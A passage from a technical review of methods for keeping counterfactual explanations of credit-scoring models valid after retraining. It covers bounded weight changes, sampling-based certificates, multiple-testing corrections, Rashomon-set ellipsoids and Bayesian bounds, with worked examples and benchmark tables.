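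APΔS was the slowest method in the benchmark. RNCE, which certifies a counterfactual for every network in its box, averaged 0.26 seconds because it did most of its computation once per base model. RNCE also used a smaller radius, so the times are not fully comparable. Still, sampling has no clear speed advantage on networks this small. It is more useful when the network is too large for an exact check or has a structure that a MILP cannot represent.

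### Does retraining pick networks at random?

Retraining changes weights in a coordinated way, because every weight responds to the same data. Take a linear model followed by a sigmoid, trained by gradient descent. One training example labelled "reject" changes weight i by

−η · s · xᵢ,

where η is the step size, s is the model's score for the example and xᵢ is the example's value for feature i. If all 100 features equal 1, as in the earlier counterfactual, every weight falls by the same amount. This is the most damaging direction for that counterfactual, and random sampling almost never produces it.

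For a bank, such an example could be a customer who matched the recommended profile, got a loan and defaulted. A few of these customers in the new data would push the model towards rejecting others with that profile. Customers who matched it and repaid would push the weights the other way, and most datasets contain both. So the worst case isn't inevitable, but its likelihood depends on the data, not on its share of the allowed weight changes.

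Uniform sampling can also overstate the size of the changes. A random draw moves each parameter by δ/2 on average. If a bank sets δ to the largest change it has seen in any parameter, most parameters will have moved by less than δ, and perhaps by less than δ/2.

Marzari and colleagues tested whether uniform sampling satisfies Hamman and colleagues' assumption that a new model's outputs match the base model's on average. They used networks with two hidden layers on credit, spam and online news data. The average difference in the score was between 0.008 and 0.034 at a radius of 0.05, and between 0.087 and 0.207 at a radius of 0.3. Statistical tests rejected the assumption for at least half of the counterfactuals in every setting.

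They also prove that the two kinds of change differ, using a small network that gives a counterfactual an output of 0.52. They state that the average over random networks is above 0.52. The correct average is about 0.5199, but the proof only requires the two numbers to differ.

Other researchers sample something closer to the cause of the weight changes. Stępka and colleagues sample retrained models, and *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* samples changes to the data, within a limit on how far the distribution can move. According to its abstract, limits on parameters can be hard to estimate and too restrictive in practice.

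### When rare bad models matter

If retraining picked a network at random from the box, many people would accept a risk of at most 0.5% in return for changing less. The main argument for APΔS is that an exact check can reject good advice because of a tiny group of networks that the bank will never train.

The few networks in Δ that reject the counterfactual matter more when something makes retraining more likely to produce them. This could happen, for instance, if there are new defaults among people with the recommended profile, or if the bank trains several candidate models and keeps the one that approves the fewest loans. An exact certificate covers whichever model the bank chooses inside Δ, but a sampled certificate doesn't, because that model may be one of the few that reject the counterfactual.

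They also matter when many people rely on the same model. Suppose a bank gives certified advice to 10,000 applicants. Even if the new network were drawn at random from the box, the advice would fail for up to 50 of them on average. The failures could be spread evenly across the possible networks, or one network in 200 could reject all 10,000 applicants. The individual certificates don't distinguish between these cases.

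Testing the certified counterfactuals on more random networks would not reveal the problem. Kostrzewa and Zięba also drew bounded weight changes at random in their benchmark, and describe them as "typical rather than adversarial". A bank could look for rare failures by using gradient descent on the weights to find damaging changes, much as ROAR does, but this search can miss some.

### Confidence after a search

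The 99.9% confidence applies to a single test of a counterfactual and radius that the bank chose before drawing the sample. APΔS runs many tests and keeps a result that passed, so an inadequate counterfactual or radius has several chances to pass by luck.

Each test has up to a 0.1% chance of a false pass, so the chance of at least one false pass in the 22 tests of the radius search above could be as high as about 2.2%. This lowers the guaranteed confidence from 99.9% for a single test to about 97.8% for the search. A search that tries 100 counterfactuals can guarantee only about 90%. The proof in Marzari and colleagues' paper applies the single-test formula to the final result and does not account for the earlier tests.

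The risk is usually smaller than these limits, because most inadequate counterfactuals have almost no chance of passing. A counterfactual that is valid for 99.4% of the box passes about once in 4,000 tests, and one valid for 99% passes about once in a million. After 100 tests, the bank can still be more than 99.99% confident that its counterfactual is valid for at least 99% of the box. Repeated testing is therefore more likely to produce a certificate that slightly overstates the valid share than one that greatly overstates it.

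One remedy is to divide the allowed error among the tests, known as a Bonferroni correction. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses it for a related problem, certifying a classifier's predictions in several stages by adding random noise to the inputs. To keep the overall confidence at 99.9%, APΔS would need 1,995 networks per test for 22 tests and 2,297 per test for 100 tests. The latter is about 67% more than for a single test.

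Another remedy is to finish the search first and then test the chosen counterfactual once on a fresh sample. The earlier tests cannot affect this result, so the 99.9% applies in full. Kostrzewa and Zięba did this in their benchmark:

| Dataset | Requests with a counterfactual | Requests certified on a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 90.4% | 85.9% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 98.9% |
| Wine quality | 99.8% | 78.0% |
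| HELOC | 99.0% | 85.4% |

On the wine data, more than a fifth of the counterfactuals that had passed during the search failed the fresh test. They could still have been valid for at least 99.5% of the box, because a counterfactual valid for 99.98% of it fails a test with 1,378 networks about 24% of the time. The search stops at the first counterfactual that passes, so it tends to return ones that could easily fail a second test.

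If the fresh test fails, the bank cannot repeat it until it passes, because that would bring back the original problem. It could look for a counterfactual further from the boundary and use a larger sample to allow for the extra test. It could also make the search stricter than the final test from the start, for example by requiring the counterfactual to pass at a slightly larger radius.

To save time, the bank could store one sample of networks and use it for many applicants, as Stępka and colleagues do with their retrained models. The stated confidence still applies to a single test for each applicant if the bank chose the counterfactual without using those networks. But an unlucky sample could produce many false certificates at once. If the bank also used the stored networks to find the counterfactual, it would need a separate sample for the final test.

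## How far do weights move when a model is retrained?

The bank can check after retraining whether its new model lies inside the allowed set Δ, but it has to choose the radius δ before it gives the advice. A larger δ is more likely to cover the next model, but applicants may then have to make bigger changes. Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to choose δ. The bank can measure how far weights move when it retrains, or it can raise δ until its counterfactuals remain valid after retraining.

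### Measuring the movement

Jiang and colleagues split each of their four datasets in half. They trained the base model on the first half and treated the second as data that arrived later. For incremental retraining, they continued training the base model on part of the new data for a few iterations. They did this five times, recorded the largest change to any parameter each time, and took the average.

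The average rose, with slight fluctuations, from 0 to about 0.3 as the share of new data grew. The larger of the two radii in the benchmark is the average for 10% of the new data.

They suggest that developers could use such measurements to link a radius to a period of time. If a bank collects that much new data in three months, for example, the radius would suit advice that has to last three months. The period matters because changes can add up. If a bank updates its model every month and each update moves a parameter by up to 0.02, that parameter could move by up to 0.24 in a year. A radius based on one update would not protect an applicant who needs a year to follow the advice.

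### Raising the radius until the advice survives

Jiang and colleagues used the second method for full retraining, where they considered it unrealistic to set a limit on parameter changes. They trained five new networks on all the data. They trained another five on the original half with 1% of the records removed, which they call leave-one-out retraining. Then they tuned δ as follows:

1. Start with a very small δ.
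2. Generate Δ-robust counterfactuals for a validation set, which is a group of people set aside for tuning.
3. Test the counterfactuals on all ten retrained networks.
4. If any counterfactual fails, increase δ and repeat from step 2. Otherwise, keep this δ.

The table compares the results with the radii measured on 10% of the new data. It also includes logistic regression.

| Dataset | Network, measured | Network, tuned | Logistic regression, measured | Logistic regression, tuned |
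|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 0.061 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.079 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GMC | 0.091 | 0.02 | 0.079 | 0.06 |
| HELOC | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.07 |

Incremental retraining on about 2% of the new data was enough to move the neural networks' weights by the tuned radius of 0.02. On HELOC, that is at most about 100 records. But the counterfactuals also remained valid after retraining on the whole dataset.

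A counterfactual certified for such a small box can survive much larger weight changes, as a linear example shows. Suppose a counterfactual has 20 features, all equal to 0.5, and the bias is fixed. To pass the check at δ = 0.02, it needs a margin of at least 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2. If retraining moves every weight by 0.08, four times the radius, with 12 weights falling and 8 rising, most of the changes cancel and the margin falls by only 4 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.16. The counterfactual is still valid, although the new model is far outside Δ.

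The certificate made the counterfactual safer by forcing it away from the decision boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that the weight changes will cancel out. If 15 weights fall by 0.08 and 5 rise, the margin falls by 0.4 and the new model rejects the applicant. Every counterfactual in the validation set survived in the ten retrained networks, so that result doesn't guarantee survival in others. Even if the five fully retrained networks are independent draws, they only rule out, at 95% confidence, a survival rate below about 55% for any one counterfactual.

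Counterfactuals without a certificate can also remain valid after retraining. On GMC, only 62% of RBR's counterfactuals passed the check at a radius of 0.02 and none passed at 0.091, but all of them were valid for every retrained network in the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Δ-robustness is conservative.

The logistic regression results show that a small radius is not always enough. The tuned radius was eight times the measured one on COMPAS and almost four times on HELOC.

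Tuning is also difficult in practice because the bank cannot train on future data when it gives the advice. Jiang and colleagues suggest leave-one-out retraining on the existing data instead. But removing 1% of old records is a mild test, and it gives little information about a model trained on loans from a different economy.

### Will the next update stay inside the box?

Jiang and colleagues' measured radius is an average of five changes, so it is a poor upper limit. Unless all five are equal, at least one exceeds the average. If future changes vary evenly around it, about half of them will exceed it too. The radius therefore describes a typical update, and the bank should expect many updates to fall outside Δ.

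In their 2026 benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba instead used the largest of ten measurements to set the radius for APΔS, the sampling method. If the next update is as likely as each of those ten to have the largest change, it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding the radius. With n measured updates the chance is 1/(n + 1), so a bank needs 99 measurements to reduce it to 1%.

Even this figure is optimistic for a real bank. Kostrzewa and Zięba made all ten updates by resampling the same pool of reserved data. A bank's next update will include data from new customers, who may differ from earlier ones in ways that resampling cannot reproduce.

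The measured radius also depends on how the bank trains. Each of the ten updates started from the base model and went through its data once, in batches of eight records. Kostrzewa and Zięba used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Adam normally moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate in one step, and the learning rate was 0.001. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling for the total change:

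| Dataset | Records in update | Steps | Rough ceiling | Measured radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0075–0.0077 |
| Diabetes | 76 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0096–0.0098 |
| Wine quality | 649 | 82 | 0.082 | 0.034–0.050 |
| HELOC | 829 | 104 | 0.104 | 0.047–0.049 |

The ranges in the last column cover five base models per dataset. On the two small datasets, the measured radius is almost equal to the ceiling, so at least one parameter must have moved in nearly the same direction at every step. The radius there depends more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on the data. If the bank doubled the learning rate, the radius would probably almost double.

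Kostrzewa and Zięba used a fixed radius of 0.005 for RNCE, which picks certified training records. Every measured radius in the table is larger, so for every base model, at least one of the ten updates fell outside RNCE's certificates, even though each update was a single pass through a small amount of data.

### Why distance fails after full retraining

When a bank retrains a network from new random weights, the new parameters can be far from the old ones even if the two networks make identical decisions.

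The first is a change in the order of the hidden nodes. In the ReLU network from the earlier examples, the first hidden node computes max(0, x₁) with output weight 1, and the second computes max(0, x₂) with output weight −1. If the two nodes swap places, along with their weights, the margin is still max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) for every input. But the first output weight changes from 1 to −1, so the largest parameter change is 2, which is 40 times the example's radius of 0.05.

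Training from a fresh start does not determine which node takes on which role. The nodes in a layer of 32, the size in Kostrzewa and Zięba's networks, can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, all of which give the same predictions.

The second is a change of scale. If a ReLU node's sum is multiplied by a positive number c, its output is multiplied by c too. Retraining could therefore produce a network in which a node's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c, with no effect on the margin. With c = 10, the first hidden node's incoming weight goes from 1 to 10 and its output weight from 1 to 0.1, so the largest change is 9. Since c can be any positive number, there is no limit to how far apart the weights of two networks with identical predictions can be.

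Scale also affects the certificate itself. The counterfactual (3, 2) has a worst margin of 0.25 in the original ReLU network at δ = 0.05. If both hidden nodes are rescaled with c = 10, the base model's margin at (3, 2) is still 1, but the worst margin becomes

0.05 × 29.75 − 0.15 × 20.25 = −1.55.

The same counterfactual now fails the check, even though the model makes the same decisions. A change of 0.05 is 5% of a weight of 1 but half of an output weight of 0.1, so a radius of 0.05 can allow a small relative change in one network and a large one in another.

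Setting each layer's radius in proportion to its weights, as VeriTraCER does, solves part of this problem. In the rescaled network, the radii would be 0.5 for the hidden layer and 0.005 for the output layer, and the worst margin would again be 0.25. But this works only if every node in a layer is rescaled by the same factor, and it doesn't account for changes in the order of the nodes.

A bank could also reorder and rescale the new network's nodes to match the old network as closely as possible before measuring the distance. The rearranged network makes the same decisions as the new one, so if it lies inside Δ, the certificate applies to the new model as well. But two separately trained networks are unlikely to be exact rearrangements of each other, so the remaining distance may still exceed any useful radius.

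Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how large the distances can be without any rearrangement. They took ten networks with different random starting weights, each trained on a different resample of the training data, and again used the largest parameter change as the radius. The radius was 0.62 to 0.71 on the breast cancer data and 0.89 to 0.96 on the diabetes data, about 80 to 100 times the radius for a one-pass update. The data and the amount of training also differed, so the new starting weights were not the only cause.

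They then ran APΔS at these radii for five people with each of three base models on both datasets, and it returned no counterfactuals. They describe this trial as deliberately small, but there is good reason to expect such results. If δ is larger than every output weight and the output bias, Δ contains a network that rejects everyone, so no counterfactual can be Δ-robust. APΔS can tolerate a few such networks, but at a radius this large the random changes may overwhelm much of what the base model learned.

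The retrained networks probably made mostly the same decisions as the base model. In the main benchmark, networks that differed from it only in their starting weights gave a different decision on an average of 4.6% of test cases. A box of weights large enough to contain such networks also contains useless ones, but a smaller box leaves out networks that would have accepted the applicant.

Even a small box contains networks that training may never reach. Suppose one input records whether someone is self-employed, and nobody in the new data is. That input is zero for every new record, so plain gradient descent does not change any of the weights on it. The box still includes networks in which each of those weights has moved by up to δ. A self-employed applicant may therefore have to do more to get a certificate, because it must also cover weight changes that this update cannot make.

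The box also allows each weight to move independently, whereas retraining moves weights together, as in the earlier linear example. In a network with 21 inputs and 20 hidden nodes, one step of gradient descent on a single record changes 420 incoming weights, but the record's 21 feature values and one number per node determine all these changes. Training on many records allows more combinations of changes, but the data still limit which ones are possible.

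### Calculating which weights training can reach

A bank could try to calculate which weights its training procedure can produce, instead of guessing a radius. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds these weights for limited changes to the training data. An earlier paper, *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), proves such bounds for datasets that gain or lose up to a set number of people.

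The user first states how the data may change. For example, up to n records may disappear, up to n may be replaced by arbitrary new ones, or up to n may have their features or labels altered within limits. The method then follows the training run and keeps an interval for every parameter:

1. At the start, each interval contains only the parameter's known starting value.
2. For each record in the batch, interval propagation bounds the network's output and then the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that the record calls for.
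3. The method combines these bounds into a range for the average gradient, assuming the n changed records do as much damage as possible.
4. It subtracts the learning rate times this range from the parameter's current interval, and moves on to the next batch.

When training ends, the intervals contain the weights of every network that training could produce from the permitted datasets. If records can be replaced, training must also clip each component of a record's gradient at some limit κ, because an arbitrary record could have an arbitrarily large gradient.

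The guarantee assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same. Fixing the starting weights removes much of the problem with node order, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a bank that retrains from new random weights. Sosnin and colleagues say that the assumptions could be relaxed, but that this would take more computation and loosen the bounds.

The intervals can become very wide. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, κ is 1, and 10 records in a batch of 1,000 may be replaced. Each replacement can change a component of the gradient by up to 2, so a single step can shift a parameter by up to 0.1 × 2 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.002. Over 100 steps, these direct effects alone could shift it by up to 0.2. The actual bounds grow faster because wider parameter intervals also widen the gradient bounds at the next step. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees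 often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

The looseness was measured on a model with ten parameters and 128 training records, one of which could have the wrong label. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals. The three slower methods treat the whole training run as one optimisation problem.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
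| Linear program | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| MILP | 16.6 | 9,020 seconds |
| Exact program | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

The exact program, which allows unknowns to be multiplied, took 54 minutes for this tiny model. For every parameter, Sosnin and colleagues found a single wrong label that pushed it to the limit of its exact interval. Interval propagation produced intervals with a total width 22 times as large. It is the practical choice for bigger networks, where it typically adds less than twice the normal training time. However, its intervals could easily be too wide to certify any counterfactual.

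Applying these bounds to counterfactuals would need little new theory. The bank would replace θᵢ − δ and θᵢ + δ in the earlier section's MILP with the calculated limits for each parameter, and the minimum would still be exact because the proof works for any set of intervals. A certificate would then cover every network that the stated training procedure can produce from the permitted data. Sosnin and colleagues already use a similar test, called "certified stable", to show that an ordinary prediction stays the same across all networks in the intervals.

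Sosnin and colleagues apply their training bounds to malicious changes to training data, requests to delete personal data, and privacy. Their method of bounding gradients extends earlier work on robust explanations, but a search of the preprint literature found no work that uses such bounds to certify counterfactuals. Deletion requests seem the most natural place to start, because a bank that has to remove a few customers' records knows what kind of change to expect, and the bounds were tightest for removed data. A year of new loans is a much larger change, and would probably make the intervals too wide.

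For incremental retraining, a bank can get a simpler bound that doesn't depend on the data. If it uses plain gradient descent and clips each gradient component to the range [−κ, κ], no step can move a parameter by more than the learning rate times κ. With a learning rate of 0.001, κ = 1 and 50 steps, no parameter can move by more than 0.05. The bank could also enforce a radius by stopping each parameter at the edge of its interval. A certificate for that radius would then hold for every update until the advice expires, but the model might become less accurate because it could not adapt fully to new data.

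## What can be guaranteed without bounding the weights?

If the bank retrains its network from new random weights, the new weights will probably fall outside any useful radius around the old ones. Several methods therefore make assumptions about something other than the size of the weight change, such as the new model's predictions, how the bank retrains, the training loss or the training data.

### Predictions that stay the same on average

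Hamman and colleagues let the weights move freely and treat the new model as random. Write m(x) for the base model's score on an input x, after the sigmoid, and M(x) for the new model's. They call a change "naturally occurring" if it meets three conditions:

1. The expected value of M(x) equals m(x) for every input.
2. No model's score changes faster than a fixed rate γ, called the Lipschitz constant. If two inputs are a Euclidean distance r apart, their scores differ by at most γr.
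3. The variance of M(x) is small wherever x resembles real data.

The guarantee has to treat the model as random because limits on the model's predictions do not protect a counterfactual in the worst case. Hamman and colleagues show that for any counterfactual, someone could design a model that agrees with the base model almost everywhere but still rejects that counterfactual.

To test a counterfactual x′, the bank draws k points x₁, …, xₖ around it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each feature. The "stability" of the counterfactual is

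R = average of [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖].

It is high when the base model gives high scores throughout the neighbourhood. If γ is an upper limit for both models, the theorem implies that

Pr[M(x′) ≥ R − ε] ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / 32γ²σ²),

where ε is a small allowance that the bank chooses. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the new model accepts the counterfactual with at least this probability.

The proof first bounds M(x′) from below. Because the new model's score cannot change faster than γ, M(x′) is at least M(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ for each point xᵢ, and so at least the average of these values. The proof then replaces the new model's average score in the neighbourhood with the base model's, which lowers the bound by at most ε.

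The replacement needs an assumption that is not among the three conditions. For every possible new model, the expected score over the neighbourhood must be within ε/2 of the base model's. The guarantee depends mostly on this assumption. The probability in the theorem covers only the random draw of the k points, and the bank can bring it closer to 100% by drawing more of them. It doesn't include the chance that retraining produces a model that breaks the assumption. The proof doesn't use the small-variance condition.

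A smaller σ does not solve the problem. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards x′, the assumption turns into the claim that M(x′) is within ε/2 of m(x′), which is nearly what the bank wanted to prove.

### The unknown Lipschitz constant

The bank also needs a γ that holds for models it has not trained yet. Hamman and colleagues used k = 1,000 and σ = 0.1 on a version of the HELOC data with 40 features, so the sampled points are about 0.63 away from the counterfactual on average. If γ is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.31. With ε = 0.02, the theorem gives a probability of at least 99.3%, but only for counterfactuals whose neighbourhood has an average score of about 0.83 or more.

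If γ is above 0.8, no counterfactual can pass at these settings, because scores never exceed 1. Trained networks can easily be that steep. On HELOC, the nearest counterfactuals were 0.11 away from the applicants on average. If an applicant's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 over that distance, γ is at least 0.9.

Hamman and colleagues therefore replace γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|, which they can observe in the base model. With this relaxation, a nearby point that scores higher than the counterfactual does not raise the test value, while the shortfall of a point that scores lower is subtracted twice. The relaxed value is never lower than the original one, so a counterfactual can pass the relaxed test and fail the original. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the relaxed test.

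Two methods use relaxed stability. T-Rex:I starts from an ordinary counterfactual and moves it by gradient ascent until its relaxed stability reaches a threshold. T-Rex:NN returns the nearest training record that reaches the threshold. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 128 nodes, far larger than those in the exact-certification benchmark. The table gives the average Euclidean distance, followed by the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid on 50 networks trained from new random weights. SNS (Stable Neighbor Search) is an earlier method that looks for regions where the score changes slowly.

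| Method | HELOC | German credit | Fetal heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.11, 13.5% | 0.48, 26.6% | 0.08, 19.7% |
| T-Rex:I | 0.29, 98.5% | 1.20, 99.2% | 0.42, 100% |
| SNS | 0.31, 97.9% | 1.44, 99.9% | 1.07, 100% |
| ROAR | 1.91, 86.3% | 6.81, 87.8% | 1.35, 98.9% |
| Nearest training record | 0.56, 51.1% | 2.50, 95.3% | 0.15, 70.5% |
| T-Rex:NN | 0.77, 84.0% | 3.04, 100% | 1.00, 100% |

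Also removing 1% of the training data made little difference to T-Rex's results. The results are good evidence that the relaxed measure finds counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes, although Hamman and colleagues chose the threshold to get high validity. They also say that T-Rex:NN's counterfactuals are realistic because they come from the data, but on the fetal heart traces their own outlier test classed about two thirds of these counterfactuals as anomalies.

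The table also casts doubt on the first condition. At the nearest counterfactuals, the base model's score is about 0.5. If the new models' scores also averaged 0.5 there, the 13.5% of HELOC cases that stayed valid would have to clear the threshold by an average of 6.4 times as much as the others missed it. The new models' average was more likely below 0.5. A search for the nearest counterfactual tends to find places where one particular network's scores are unusually high, and a retrained network won't reproduce all of those high scores. Hamman and colleagues illustrate this themselves with regions where the original network gives high scores because it overfitted a few records, and retrained networks do not.

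The theorem applies only if retraining does not shift the average score anywhere, the new model is consistent with the assumed γ, and its scores around the counterfactual are close to the base model's. A recession that lowers everyone's score would violate the first requirement.

### Why neither kind of change includes the other

Marzari and colleagues proved that naturally-occurring changes and bounded changes are different sets, and neither includes all of the other. The previous section's reordered networks, which make identical predictions, illustrate that a naturally-occurring change need not be bounded.

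For the second half, they use the small network mentioned earlier, which has two hidden ReLU nodes, and the counterfactual (1, 0.8). The first node's value is 1 and the second's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the output is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. They then let each of the six weights vary uniformly by up to 0.3:

- The first node's sum is always positive, so its average value stays at 1.
- The second node's sum has an average of 0.48 but can be anywhere from −0.06 to 1.02.
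- In about 0.6% of random networks, that sum is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero. This raises the node's average value to 0.480125.
- The output weights still average 1 and −1, so the average output is 0.519875.

The average misses 0.52 by only 0.000125, which would make no difference to an applicant. The much larger shifts that Marzari and colleagues measured on real data, described earlier, matter more.

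The example also depends on how the networks are drawn. Naturally-occurring change describes a random process, whereas Δ is a set of networks without probabilities. A different way of choosing networks from the same Δ could leave the average unchanged. A bank that knows its weights moved by less than δ therefore doesn't know whether Hamman and colleagues' conditions hold, and it needs a separate guarantee for each kind of change.

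### Sampling the retraining process

Stępka and colleagues avoid assumptions about weights and scores by training new models and counting how many accept the counterfactual. Their method, BetaRCE, works as follows:

1. The bank lists what may vary when it retrains, such as the random seed, the layer sizes or the training records.
2. It draws k combinations from this list at random and trains a model with each.
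3. It counts how many of these models accept the counterfactual.
4. From the count, it calculates how confident it can be that at least a target share of all such models would accept.

The last step uses a Beta distribution to describe uncertainty about an unknown share. It starts from a prior, Beta(a, b), then adds 1 to a for every model that accepts and 1 to b for every model that rejects.

For example, a test might use 32 models and require 95% confidence that at least 90% of all models accept the counterfactual. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every share is equally plausible at the start. If all 32 models accept, the posterior is Beta(33, 1). The probability that the true share of accepting models is below 90% is 0.9³³, or 3.1%, which is under the 5% limit, so the counterfactual passes. If one model rejects, this probability rises to 14.4% and the counterfactual fails.

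BetaRCE actually uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to shares near 0 and 1. All 32 models must still accept:

| Prior | Confidence if all 32 accept | Confidence if 31 accept | Fewest models that could pass, if all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 96.9% | 85.6% | 28 |
| Jeffreys | 99.1% | 91.8% | 18 |

The last column shows how much the prior can matter. With 18 models, a counterfactual that is valid for exactly 90% of retrained models would pass 15% of the time. With 32 models, it would pass 3.4% of the time, so the 95% confidence holds whichever prior the bank uses.

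The test also rejects many good counterfactuals. One that is valid for 95% of retrained models passes only 19% of the time, and one that is valid for 99% passes 72% of the time. At a target of 80%, a counterfactual can still pass if up to two of the 32 models reject it.

To find a counterfactual that passes, BetaRCE starts with one from any other method, tries random points in growing spheres around it, and returns the nearest one that passes. It requires only the models' decisions, so it also works with decision trees. Training the 32 models takes the most computation, but the bank can reuse them for every applicant.

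### What BetaRCE achieved

Stępka and colleagues tested networks with three layers of 128 nodes. They varied the architecture, resampled the training data ("bootstrap") or changed only the random seed. The table compares the original counterfactuals with those from BetaRCE at a 90% target. Each distance is the sum of the changes to all features.

| Dataset and change | Valid before | Valid with BetaRCE | Distance before | Distance with BetaRCE |
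|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, architecture | 93.9% | 97.5% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes, bootstrap | 85.2% | 93.7% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes, seed | 85.3% | 90.2% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| HELOC, architecture | 86.2% | 93.5% | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| HELOC, bootstrap | 79.4% | 88.0% | 2.78 | 4.50 |
| HELOC, seed | 75.2% | 90.2% | 2.78 | 2.91 |

The paper calls the shortfall on HELOC with bootstrap negligible and attributes it to the confidence level, but that explanation is hard to accept. Even if 95% of the counterfactuals were valid for exactly 90% of new networks, the other 5% would have to be valid for only half of those networks to bring the average down to 88%.

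A more likely cause is that the search uses the same 32 networks as the test. When all 32 networks accept a counterfactual that the bank chose without using them, the Jeffreys calculation predicts that 98.5% of new networks will accept it on average. All six results are below this figure. As with APΔS, the search favours points that suit the sampled networks, and a final test on new networks would remove this bias.

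BetaRCE also didn't always give the best trade-off between robustness and distance. RobX, an earlier method with no such guarantee, reached 95.7% robustness on HELOC with bootstrap at a distance of 3.94. However, RobX needs tuning for each dataset, while BetaRCE's settings have a direct meaning.

The guarantee applies if the next model comes from the listed process, with each setting as likely as it was in the sample. The target share is an average over the whole list, so if 5% of the sampled models have five layers, a counterfactual could meet a 90% target and still fail on every five-layer network. When Stępka and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a kind of change missing from the sample, validity usually held, but it fell by as much as four percentage points when that change was bootstrap resampling.

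### Models that fit the data almost equally well

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) defines the set of new models as a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible loss. Models in this set can have quite different weights.

For a linear model trained with squared error, this set is exactly an ellipsoid around the best parameters. For the logistic loss that classifiers normally use, ElliCE approximates the set with an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the data determine the weights more precisely.

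The worst margin over the ellipsoid then has a simple formula:

(base model's margin at x′) − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

This is the earlier Euclidean formula for linear models, with the features rescaled according to how precisely their weights can be estimated from the data. The bank can check a counterfactual without a solver.

In the two-feature example, the counterfactual (0.7, 0.86) has a margin of 0.16. Suppose ε is 0.001 and H is diagonal, with an entry of 0.2 for each weight. The penalty is 0.111, so the worst margin is 0.049 and the counterfactual passes. If the entry for the second weight were only 0.05, because the data constrained it less, the penalty would be 0.186 and the counterfactual would fail.

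Rare characteristics can therefore greatly reduce an applicant's worst margin. Suppose one input records self-employment and nobody in the training data is self-employed. Only regularisation, a small penalty on large weights, then limits the input's weight. With a regularisation strength of 0.001, as in the paper's linear models, self-employment reduces an applicant's worst margin by at least 1.41. A box with δ = 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.1 for the same input.

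A bank that implements the formula should check the scale of H, because the paper defines the loss as an average over n training records but omits the division by n from its printed formula for H. With 1,000 records and little regularisation, the printed formula would make the ellipsoid about 32 times too narrow.

For neural networks, ElliCE freezes the hidden layers and applies the ellipsoid only to the last layer's weights. The guarantee therefore does not cover a network whose hidden layers the bank has also retrained, even if that network fits the data equally well. Turbal and colleagues describe this approach as capturing local rather than global differences between models.

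They nevertheless tested ElliCE on fully retrained networks, and on networks that they produced by adding random noise to the weights ("dropout") or by deliberately perturbing them. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every network in the test group accepted it. The table shows the share that were robust and the average Euclidean distance on HELOC, for methods that return training records:

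| Method | New seeds | Dropout | Deliberate perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 4.91 | 100%, 5.06 |
| Interval abstraction | 100%, 4.00 | 100%, 5.67 | 96%, 5.70 |
| T-Rex | 83%, 3.12 | 1%, 3.07 | 0%, 2.77 |

ElliCE's counterfactuals required 11% to 13% less change than those from the interval abstraction. On German credit, the two methods were much closer, with robustness of at least 98% and distances that differed by 8% or less. ElliCE was also faster, taking 1.8 seconds on HELOC, compared with 242 seconds for the interval abstraction and 7 seconds for T-Rex.

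Turbal and colleagues tuned each method's tolerance on separate validation data to maximise validity and robustness. The experiment therefore shows how well each method performs when a bank can tune it on the kind of change the bank expects. It doesn't show that the retrained networks lay inside the ellipsoid, and with new hidden layers they could not have been inside it.

The guarantee holds only if the next model lies in the ellipsoid. For a linear model, this roughly means that it fits the original training data almost as well as the base model does. A model that fits next year's loans very well may not be covered, because it may fit last year's poorly. Even a model that is nearly optimal on the original data can lie outside the ellipsoid if the true Rashomon set extends beyond this approximation.

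### A Bayesian bound on the update

In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) work with models that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. This distribution, called the posterior, describes which weights are plausible given the data. The model's score is the average score of networks drawn from the posterior.

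Their method, PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations), looks for a counterfactual with a high average score and little variation between the plausible networks. It uses a generative model of the data to keep the advice realistic. If the average score is at least c, and retraining replaces the old posterior with a new one, their theorem guarantees that

new average score ≥ c − 2√(K/2),

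where K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new posterior and the old. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

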